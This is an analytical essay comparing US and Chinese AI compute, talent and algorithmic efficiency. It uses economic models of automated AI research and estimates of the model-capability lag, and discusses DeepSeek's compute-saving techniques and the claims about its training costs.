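Neither country puts all its compute into one project, so the ratio between their largest projects can differ from the national ratio. A country with less compute can partly make up for that by concentrating it. Suppose the United States has 10 times as much accessible compute as China, the biggest American lab has a fifth of American compute, and a Chinese national project gets half of China's. The American lab would then have four times as much compute as the Chinese project. If China put all its compute into the project, the American lab would have twice as much. The United States could also combine its labs' compute, which would raise the ratio again.

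So far China's compute is quite spread out. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that its chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute, equivalent to around 1.1 million H100s. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the 60 or so very large AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026 were in China.

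Liang also says that these sites have capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. China's 10% would then be about 4.4 million, of which Horinger has roughly 2%. A Chinese project that used a quarter of China's total would have as much compute as Colossus 2. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that China could support at least one project on the scale of the largest American site.

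The Chinese government could not easily do so with Huawei's chips alone. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910Cs, equal in computing power to about 690,000 H100s, or 60% of Colossus 2. A larger project would need to include many American chips, and the government can't simply requisition those that Chinese companies rent in Thailand or Malaysia.

Concentration would also take compute away from other users. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's largest cloud company already leases a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, so some concentration exists. But ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and serving them takes chips that a national project could use. American companies face the same choice between research and customers, and IFP says the leading ones now use more compute to develop new models than to serve the public. A Chinese lab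 with a tenth of the national compute and few customers might therefore have more compute for experiments than a bigger company with a popular chatbot.

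## What happens to talent and compute when AI does the research?

Once AI does the research, a lab needs compute to run its automated researchers as well as its experiments. A country with ten times the compute can then run ten times as many of both, however few engineers it trains. A simple economic model shows how far this would shift the balance between the United States and China, and which assumptions matter most.

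### A worked example

Let R stand for the research a country gets done, K for its compute and L for its research labour. The simplest formula that gives both inputs equal weight is R = √(K × L), a form of the Cobb–Douglas function from economics. Doubling both inputs doubles R, while doubling only one raises it by 41%.

Country A has 10 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers, so its R is √10, or 3.16. Country B has 1 unit of compute and 3 units of researchers, so its R is √3, or 1.73, and A leads by 1.8 to 1. With equal workforces A would lead by 3.2 to 1, so B's extra researchers nearly halve A's lead. These inputs roughly resemble the real ones, since American developers have 7 to 10 times as much accessible compute as Chinese developers, and China has about 3.6 times as many active AI researchers as the United States.

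If AI takes over half of the labour tasks, labour becomes a mix of human work, H, and AI work, M. With equal weights again, L = √(H × M). AI work is proportional to the compute that runs it, so if both countries use the same share of their compute to run AI, A has ten times as much AI work as B. Compute now has three-quarters of the weight in R and people have a quarter, so A's lead rises to 10^0.75 × (1/3)^0.25, or about 4.3 to 1. When AI does all the labour, people drop out of the formula and A leads by 10 to 1.

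| Share of labour tasks that AI does | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 to 1 |
| A quarter | 2.8 to 1 |
| Half | 4.3 to 1 |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 to 1 |
| All | 10 to 1 |

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. If Chinese labs had reached the same level, A would be about 2.8 to 1. That's a loose reading of the estimate, because a person still supervises work that "AI leads".

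The equal weights are a guess and may overstate talent's importance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a formula like this, a lab that spends efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to its weight. The AI Futures Project says OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If compute's weight were six times labour's, A would lead by about 6 to 1 before AI did any of the work. But OpenAI's compute spending presumably includes chips that serve customers, so compute's weight in research is probably lower.

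Cobb–Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one holds research back; when it is above 1, they are substitutes and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. The general formula with equal weights is R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

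Before automation, A's lead depends on σ. It is only 1.2 to 1 if σ is 0.5, but 2.3 to 1 if σ is 2. With perfect complements the two countries tie, because A has too few researchers to use all its compute, while B has more than its compute can keep busy. The tie depends on the units, though. If both countries had more researchers than their compute could keep busy, only compute would limit research, and A would already lead by 10 to 1. Automation therefore makes chips more important only to the extent that a shortage of researchers was holding research back.

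After full automation, the comparison between the two countries no longer depends on σ. A has ten times as much experiment compute and ten times as much labour, so under constant returns (ten times every input gives ten times the output) it does ten times the research. People who disagree about bottlenecks can agree on this ratio, but they will still disagree about how fast either country progresses.

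### Relaxing the assumptions

The 10 to 1 result holds only if both sides have equally good models. Cunningham and colleagues write the AI workforce as C^γ × K, where C measures model capability and K here is the compute that runs the model. They estimate from older data that γ is 0.15 to 0.3 when C is the exponential of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. One extra point on that index then has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies. If A's models were five points better, its effective workforce would be 21 to 45 times as large as B's, and its lead under full automation would be between 15 to 1 and 21 to 1. These numbers are shaky because γ comes from two studies of different tasks and model generations.

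They may also understate what a better model is worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that formulas like this let enough weak researchers replace any strong one. Under such a formula, enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that's wrong, a country with weaker models can't make up for them by running more copies, and B couldn't run more copies anyway.

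Human researchers still add to a lab's labour when AI can do their jobs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) define labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies a lab can run. If B's compute ran enough copies to do as much work as one unit of researchers, B would have 4 units of labour and A would have 11. A's lead in research would then be 5.2 to 1. It would approach 10 to 1 only if the copies greatly outnumbered the human researchers.

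AI researchers would probably far outnumber human ones, even in China. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though they say the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. By the same arithmetic, a Chinese lab with a tenth of that compute could run 2 million, far more than China's 51,000 human AI researchers. This assumes that an expert-level model would need no more compute to run than today's models, and it may well need more.

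The assumption that matters most for China is that AI can eventually do every research task. If some tasks stay human-only, the number of human researchers limits total research labour, even with unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli treats research as a large set of complementary tasks, of which AI can do a share α. Total research labour then can't exceed H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where H is the number of human researchers and σ now describes how well one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a team can do at most 5.9 times what its people could do alone if half the tasks are automated, and about 370 times if 90% are. With σ at zero and half the tasks automated, the limit is just twice, the same as in Kwa's example of a researcher who spends half the day coding.

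This ceiling rises in proportion to the number of people. If AI labour became so plentiful that both countries reached the ceiling, B would again have three times as much labour as A, and A's lead would fall back to 1.8 to 1, where it was before automation. Under Tadepalli's formula, with half the tasks automated and experiments still carrying half the weight, A's lead in the example peaks at about 3.3 to 1, when B's AI workforce is worth about a quarter of its human one. The lead then shrinks as AI labour becomes more plentiful. So more AI labour doesn't always favour the country with more chips, because people can become the scarce input while some work still requires them.

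While AI labour is expensive, B can usefully automate a smaller share of tasks than A. Automating more tasks spreads the same compute over more work, so beyond a certain point it is better to leave the remaining tasks to people. In Tadepalli's model, that point comes when the share of tasks automated equals AI's share of total labour. If B has one unit of AI labour and three of human labour, it gains nothing by automating more than 25% of tasks. A, with ten units of AI labour and one of human labour, keeps gaining until 91%.

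The ratio also depends on how much of each country's compute is concentrated in one project. Under full automation, a project's research depends on its own compute, so the 4 to 1 ratio between the biggest American lab and a Chinese national project in the earlier example would apply to their research as well. In 2025 the AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese project with 10% of the world's AI compute and a leading American company with 15–20%, a lead of only 1.5 to 2 times. That scenario assumed China held 15% of the world's compute. Epoch AI's newer figure is about 10%, so the project would need all of China's compute to reach the same share.

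### From research to progress

A country that does ten times the research doesn't progress ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues and Tadepalli both use a standard growth equation. If S is the quality of a lab's software, then

growth in S per year = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ covers duplication. If it is below 1, researchers working in parallel get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, and doubling R less than doubles progress. The exponent β covers ideas getting harder to find. Labs only get to remove duplicate text from their training data once, for instance, and the next improvement takes more work.

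In this example, λ = 0.5, β = 1, δ = 1, and both countries start with S = 1. B does 1 unit of research and A does 10. In a year, B's software improves by 1, to 2, and A's improves by √10, or 3.16, to 4.16. Ten times the research has made A's software about twice as good as B's. However long they continue, A's software will never be more than 3.2 times as good.

Those numbers are for a constant R. Better software raises R when research is automated, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. The outcome then depends on r, which is λ divided by β. If r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the gains in R, so growth slows and A's advantage settles at a fixed multiple. If r is above 1, each improvement raises R by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next, and A's advantage keeps growing.

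Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from a study of three fields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A country that started late would fall much further behind than it would at a steady pace. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, a country six months behind would have software about 2.5 times less efficient than the leader's. On the accelerating path, the same lag would make its software about 40 times less efficient by the time the leader's progress was ten times faster.

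But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Tadepalli assumes that λ can't exceed 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. The estimate of researchers' contribution probably includes gains that came from chips, because compute grew along with the workforce during the years in the data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would inflate r, and their equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

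Other estimates of r are closer to the threshold. The central estimates Tadepalli collects include 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It measures how fast models become cheaper to run, which determines how many automated researchers fit on a given stock of chips. r has to exceed the threshold, and AI has to take over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli thinks AI probably does the second. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not a probability because the simulations drew from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

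Cunningham and colleagues found that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. By their rough calibration, that would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over that time, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain would be about 9% a point. They also say the gain per point has been rising.

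In the equation, each country's software depends only on its own research. In practice, labs learn from each other's papers and hire each other's staff, which narrows the gap between the two countries' values of S even when the research behind them is very unequal.

### Can labour replace experiments?

The argument over how much faster AI could make research is mostly about σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and labour. If the two are substitutes, automated researchers can design better experiments and run fewer of them, but if they are complements, the researchers have to wait for chips. Epoch AI said in a post that it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI, and pointed out that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the post but disputes its conclusion.

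Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and they inferred σ from how much labs changed their compute per employee in response. The more easily compute can replace labour, the larger that increase should be. In their baseline model σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

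Their other model assumes that what matters is the number of experiments near the scale of the best current models. Those models have grown so quickly that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more labour would be almost useless without more experiments.

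| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of the checks as qualitatively similar. That's generous, because changing how they calculate the price of compute lowers the estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies weak complements rather than substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

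The weakest part of the data is research compute, which couldn't be observed. It was estimated from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and that ratio was applied to every lab in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error doesn't affect the results. If it changed, both results could be wrong, and nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. The problem is worse for the frontier-scale model, which controls for training compute. Its research compute is just training compute divided by three, so there is little left for prices to explain, and a result near zero is partly a product of this set-up.

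The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu filled in many of the wages from job adverts and sites like Glassdoor. The four companies were all responding to the same fall in chip prices, so they don't provide much independent evidence. The estimates come from years when labs grew by hiring people, so they may not apply to a workforce of millions of AI copies. The paper does show that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models, but its data can't show whether they do.

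Under the frontier-scale view, a lab with a tenth of a larger lab's compute can run just as many experiments relative to its biggest model, if that model is a tenth of the size. But the only sure way for it to learn what works at ten times that size is to use as much compute as the larger lab.

### A thousand times the talent

In 2025 the AI Futures Project used its model to argue that a shortage of compute would limit what talent could do. It supposed that AI had increased the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI employee as good as the best human researchers, while compute stayed the same. In the model, progress sped up by a factor of only 25. The project concluded that on this scale a two- to fourfold advantage in human talent "barely even registers".

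That conclusion doesn't quite follow. If 1,000 times the talent gives 25 times the speed, and each doubling helps by the same proportion, then doubling the talent gives 1.4 times the speed and quadrupling it gives 1.9 times. The first few doublings should help more than that if compute becomes a tighter constraint as the workforce grows. But the thousandfold increase also included a jump in the quality of the talent, so numbers alone may help less. An advantage of 40% to 90% isn't negligible, but it would be too small to cancel a tenfold gap in compute.

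The estimate came from a model, and such models differ widely. A 25-fold speed-up takes a thousand times the talent in the AI Futures Project's model, but only ten times with Chan and colleagues' numbers.

The AI Futures Project has since built a more detailed model, which separates coding from research taste. In this model, faster coding helps less and less as compute for experiments runs short. Better taste can keep progress accelerating for longer because it partly makes up for the shortage by getting more out of each experiment. However, taste is the skill AI has been slowest to acquire. The 2026 version also includes the time it takes to retrain an AI model before the lab benefits from an improvement, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

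METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with the newer model's 33. This simpler model assumes neither full automation of coding nor superhuman taste, and most of its simulations still end with 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. But it assumes compute keeps growing at current rates, so its results are little help in predicting what a country could do with a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips.

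### Evidence on the bottleneck from 2026

The best evidence that experiments matter is how much labs spend on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, and they report similar ratios for Chinese companies. Epoch AI noted that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs, spend far more on experiments than on final runs even though they can read what others publish. They could have avoided much of that spending if copying published work were enough.

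In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks AI labour is worth taking chips away from other research. But it didn't publish the starting share, so the current share could still be small.

Spending shows that labs value experiments, but not how badly they would cope without more of them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this "mixed". Small experiments may not reveal much about what works in the largest models, and some algorithms do bring much bigger gains at large scale. Yet researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve a shortage of compute for experiments, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training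 runs by the same proportion. A lab that uses the savings to train a bigger model would face the same shortage again.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies the time it takes to train each new generation of models as another obstacle, and describes plausible workarounds for both this and the fixed supply of compute. Training runs can take three months or more, which slows both countries. Adding researchers, human or automated, shortens a run only if they find a more efficient way to train.

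In a July note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) listed data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks. They found the evidence for none of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get and measure how much they achieve. Labs could more cheaply ask research managers how much faster they'd go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. No lab has published such results.

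Uncertainty about whether labour can replace experiments matters less for the comparison between countries than one might expect. If it can't, a severe compute bottleneck would slow automated research everywhere, but a country with ten times the chips would still be ahead. If it can, the same country could run ten times the automated labour. The cases that help China are those in which the scarce input is something other than chips or AI copies.

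### The best case for talent

One such case is a long period of partial automation, in which AI does most tasks almost for free and the pace of progress depends on the work people still have to do. The country with three times as many people who can do that work then has an advantage, as in the example, where the ratio returns to 1.8 to 1.

How long this would last depends on how quickly the work that only people can do shrinks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and fits a curve to how long 96 test tasks take skilled people. By this estimate, each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. METR has measured a doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, if people were still doing half the work today, they would be doing about 4% of it in a year, so China's engineers would have little time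 to benefit.

But task length may be the wrong measure for the work that stays human. A good researcher can decide in five minutes which of ten promising experiments should get the chips, and being able to finish a week-long coding task doesn't make a model better at that decision. In Anthropic's tests, Claude's suggestions rarely beat the human's next step when that step was already strong. If AI improves slowly at this kind of judgement, human judgement could remain decisive long after AI does nearly all of the hours of work.

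Good judgement also offsets a shortage of compute. A team that picks experiments twice as well gets as much from its chips as a team with twice as many chips. If experiments are the only bottleneck, B could match A by choosing experiments ten times as well. If labour and experiments are weighted equally and AI does all the other work, B would have to choose a hundred times as well, because A also has ten times the automated labour. Neither seems likely for a whole country, since A has good researchers too, but a small group with an unusually good idea could do it for a while.

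This argument depends on a few exceptional people, the group in which China's lead is smallest. Only 1.2 times as many authors at the leading AI conference work in China as in the United States. If country B has 1.2 units of researchers instead of 3, it is behind by 2.9 to 1 before AI does any of the research. For talent to offset the compute gap, China would need to keep or win back more of its best researchers while their judgement still matters.

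## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute that American developers can use, yet their best models are only about four to eight months behind. This is mostly because algorithms improve so quickly that a tenfold shortage of compute sets a country back less than a year, provided it keeps up with everyone else's ideas. Some Chinese researchers also get far more out of each chip, but that is a smaller part of the explanation.

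### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's combined benchmark index has the longest record. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI uses a method from school exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and so gives each model one overall score. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 13 times V4 Pro's.

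DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of two months. Much of the difference between that estimate and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both got 96% on questions from a public university maths contest. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so I trust its figure more than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

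The gap looked smaller by summer. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks.

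Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed it was about six months behind overall. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model but was 11 to 12 points behind the best ones on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

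Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are differences in performance scores and can't be converted into months. They also shrink when both countries' models get close to full marks on a test.

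Reports in November 2026, including *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), put China's lag at up to nine months. *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) traces such a figure to a report by The Information on internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. Researchers in those discussions put the current gap at three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if Chinese labs could no longer train on the outputs of American models.

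| Source of the estimate | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks |
| CAISI, April 2026 | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, partly on unpublished tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | about 6 months | GLM-5.2 and American models, partly on unpublished tests |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Best open-weight and closed models, from any country |
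| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Insiders' own judgement |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, so the figure is a useful hint about Chinese models in general, but it leaves out any stronger closed ones.

### What a tenfold gap should cost

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab can reach a given level of capability with a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier.

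This makes it possible to estimate how far behind a country with less compute should be. A lab's effective compute is its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year and compute grows 3.3-fold, as the world's total does, effective compute grows about 20-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 20, or 0.77 years (about nine months), and a sevenfold gap to a lag of about eight months.

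That is almost exactly the lag CAISI measured in April. The calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and put the same share of their compute into their best models. So to be only eight months behind, Chinese labs need to be as good as American labs at saving compute, but not better.

A four-month lag would be harder to explain, because it corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only 2.7 to 1. Better Chinese algorithms, distillation (training on the outputs of American models) or something else would have to make up the rest.

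But the lag would also shorten if progress sped up in both countries. If efficiency started to improve 36-fold a year in both, the same tenfold gap would mean a lag of six months instead of nine, although China would be just as far behind in effective compute. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the lag is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

### How Chinese labs save compute

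Chinese labs have published several ways of getting more from their chips. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses a design called mixture of experts, in which most of the model is divided into small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the 256 experts in a layer, and only the 8 with the highest scores run, along with one more that runs for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

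Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters used per token × the number of training tokens. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model with fewer than 671 billion parameters could match V3.

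DeepSeek also found more efficient forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. A model normally keeps two lists of numbers in memory for every earlier token, one used to judge whether the token is relevant and one holding what it contributes. In a long document, these lists fill up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a single short list for each token and computes both lists from it. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model reported that V2 needed 93% less memory for this than the company's previous large model, and that its maximum speed of producing text was 5.8 times as high. V2 also introduced the company's mixture-of-experts design at large scale, so the change in attention doesn't account for all of the speedup.

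A later DeepSeek model, V3.2, uses sparse attention. A small scorer that uses little compute rates all the earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism then processes only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one token in 62. The overall saving is smaller because the scorer still has to process every earlier token. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says such methods have made attention simpler "by an order of magnitude". The saving would be especially useful for automated researchers, which spend much of their time reading long files and records of their own work.

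DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) saves compute in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The older standard method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how good each attempt will be. GRPO doesn't need this second model. The main model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

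advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training pushes the model towards the right ones. The lab no longer has to train the second model, but it has to generate several answers to every question, which still takes a lot of inference.

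### DeepSeek's $6 million model

The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which brings the total to $5.6 million. This figure gave many people the impression in January 2025 that DeepSeek had built for $6 million what American companies had spent billions on.

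The report said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. If DeepSeek spent nine times as much on experiments as on the final run, as OpenAI did in 2024, V3's research and training would have cost about $56 million in compute alone. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, cost an extra $294,000, again counting only compute.

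American models also cost less than the story implied. Amodei wrote at the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The billions that American companies spend cover research, chips and customer service, so they are not comparable with the cost of one training run.

DeepSeek's V3 was still an achievement. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better Nvidia chips. But GPT-4 was 21 months older. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a lab that just kept up with the field could have matched GPT-4 with about a 23rd of the compute by the time V3 came out. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 used about a sixth, but it was also a better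 model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was roughly where the trend would put a good lab.

In September 2026, US agencies gave another reason to doubt the figure when they claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate V3's cost. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". There is even less evidence about V4. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's V4 report doesn't say which chips the company used for training. American officials say it used smuggled Nvidia Blackwells.

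### Does having less compute make labs more inventive?

To close the gap with better algorithms, Chinese labs would have to gain more from them than American labs do. Epoch AI doubts that they can, because inventing new methods takes experiments that need compute. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models.

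Some methods also help more at larger scale, as the Transformer did. Suppose a new technique doubles the effective compute of a small lab and quadruples that of a lab with ten times as much compute. Once both adopt it, the larger lab's advantage in effective compute grows from 10x to 20x. A Chinese lab could invent such a technique and still end up further behind.

Copying a method takes less compute than inventing it, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute. However, a lab that learns of a new method still has to do a new training run, and its rivals keep improving in the meantime.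 American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods. Epoch AI argues that if both sides adopt every good idea, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

These arguments conflict slightly. If American labs make most of the big discoveries, Chinese labs have more to copy, so copying helps them more than it helps American labs. But it stops helping once they have caught up in algorithms, and they will still have a tenth as much compute as American labs. Copying can explain why China is only months behind, but China can't get ahead by copying.

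The usual reply is that scarcity makes labs efficient. Burke says that Chinese labs found more efficient attention methods because they couldn't just "throw more compute" at the problem, as American labs initially did. Epoch AI partly agrees. A lab with little compute has more reason to try an unusual method that might save a lot, while a lab planning an enormous training run has more to lose if the method fails.

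Epoch AI's data offer some evidence that better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used 4.2 × 10^24 operations of training compute, and it scored 145 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 150 with about 16 times as much compute. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 147 with about 120 times as much, although Epoch thinks Grok was inefficient for its size. The compute figures for the two American models are speculative, and the comparison doesn't show how much of Kimi's efficiency came from better algorithms and how much from distillation. CAISI's results for V4 Pro also suggest that Chinese models may be better at benchmarks than at real work.

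Prices show a smaller advantage. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But a weaker model should be cheaper. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and the saving was useful but far less than tenfold. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

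IAPS argues that if a shortage of compute were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips, and universities, which have very little compute, would be producing a growing share of the best algorithms. Neither is happening. This is evidence against the claim that export controls have helped China overall, though they clearly did push Chinese labs to work on efficiency.

### Evidence that algorithms drive progress

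By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that algorithms matter more than the size of the final training run. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in the post on pacing the frontier that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also said public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

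China has enough chips for runs of that size. Huawei's campus at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the campus ran at 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may well do worse than that in a large training run, but even at 20% the run would take about ten weeks. So China's shortage of compute doesn't prevent it from training a model the size of most 2026 Claudes, but China lacks Anthropic's knowledge of how to get so much out of 10^26 operations.

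Kaplan's remark about public estimates also weakens the case that scarcity has made Chinese labs unusually efficient. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for other American models as well, those models are more efficient than they look, and the Chinese advantage in Epoch AI's data is smaller or doesn't exist.

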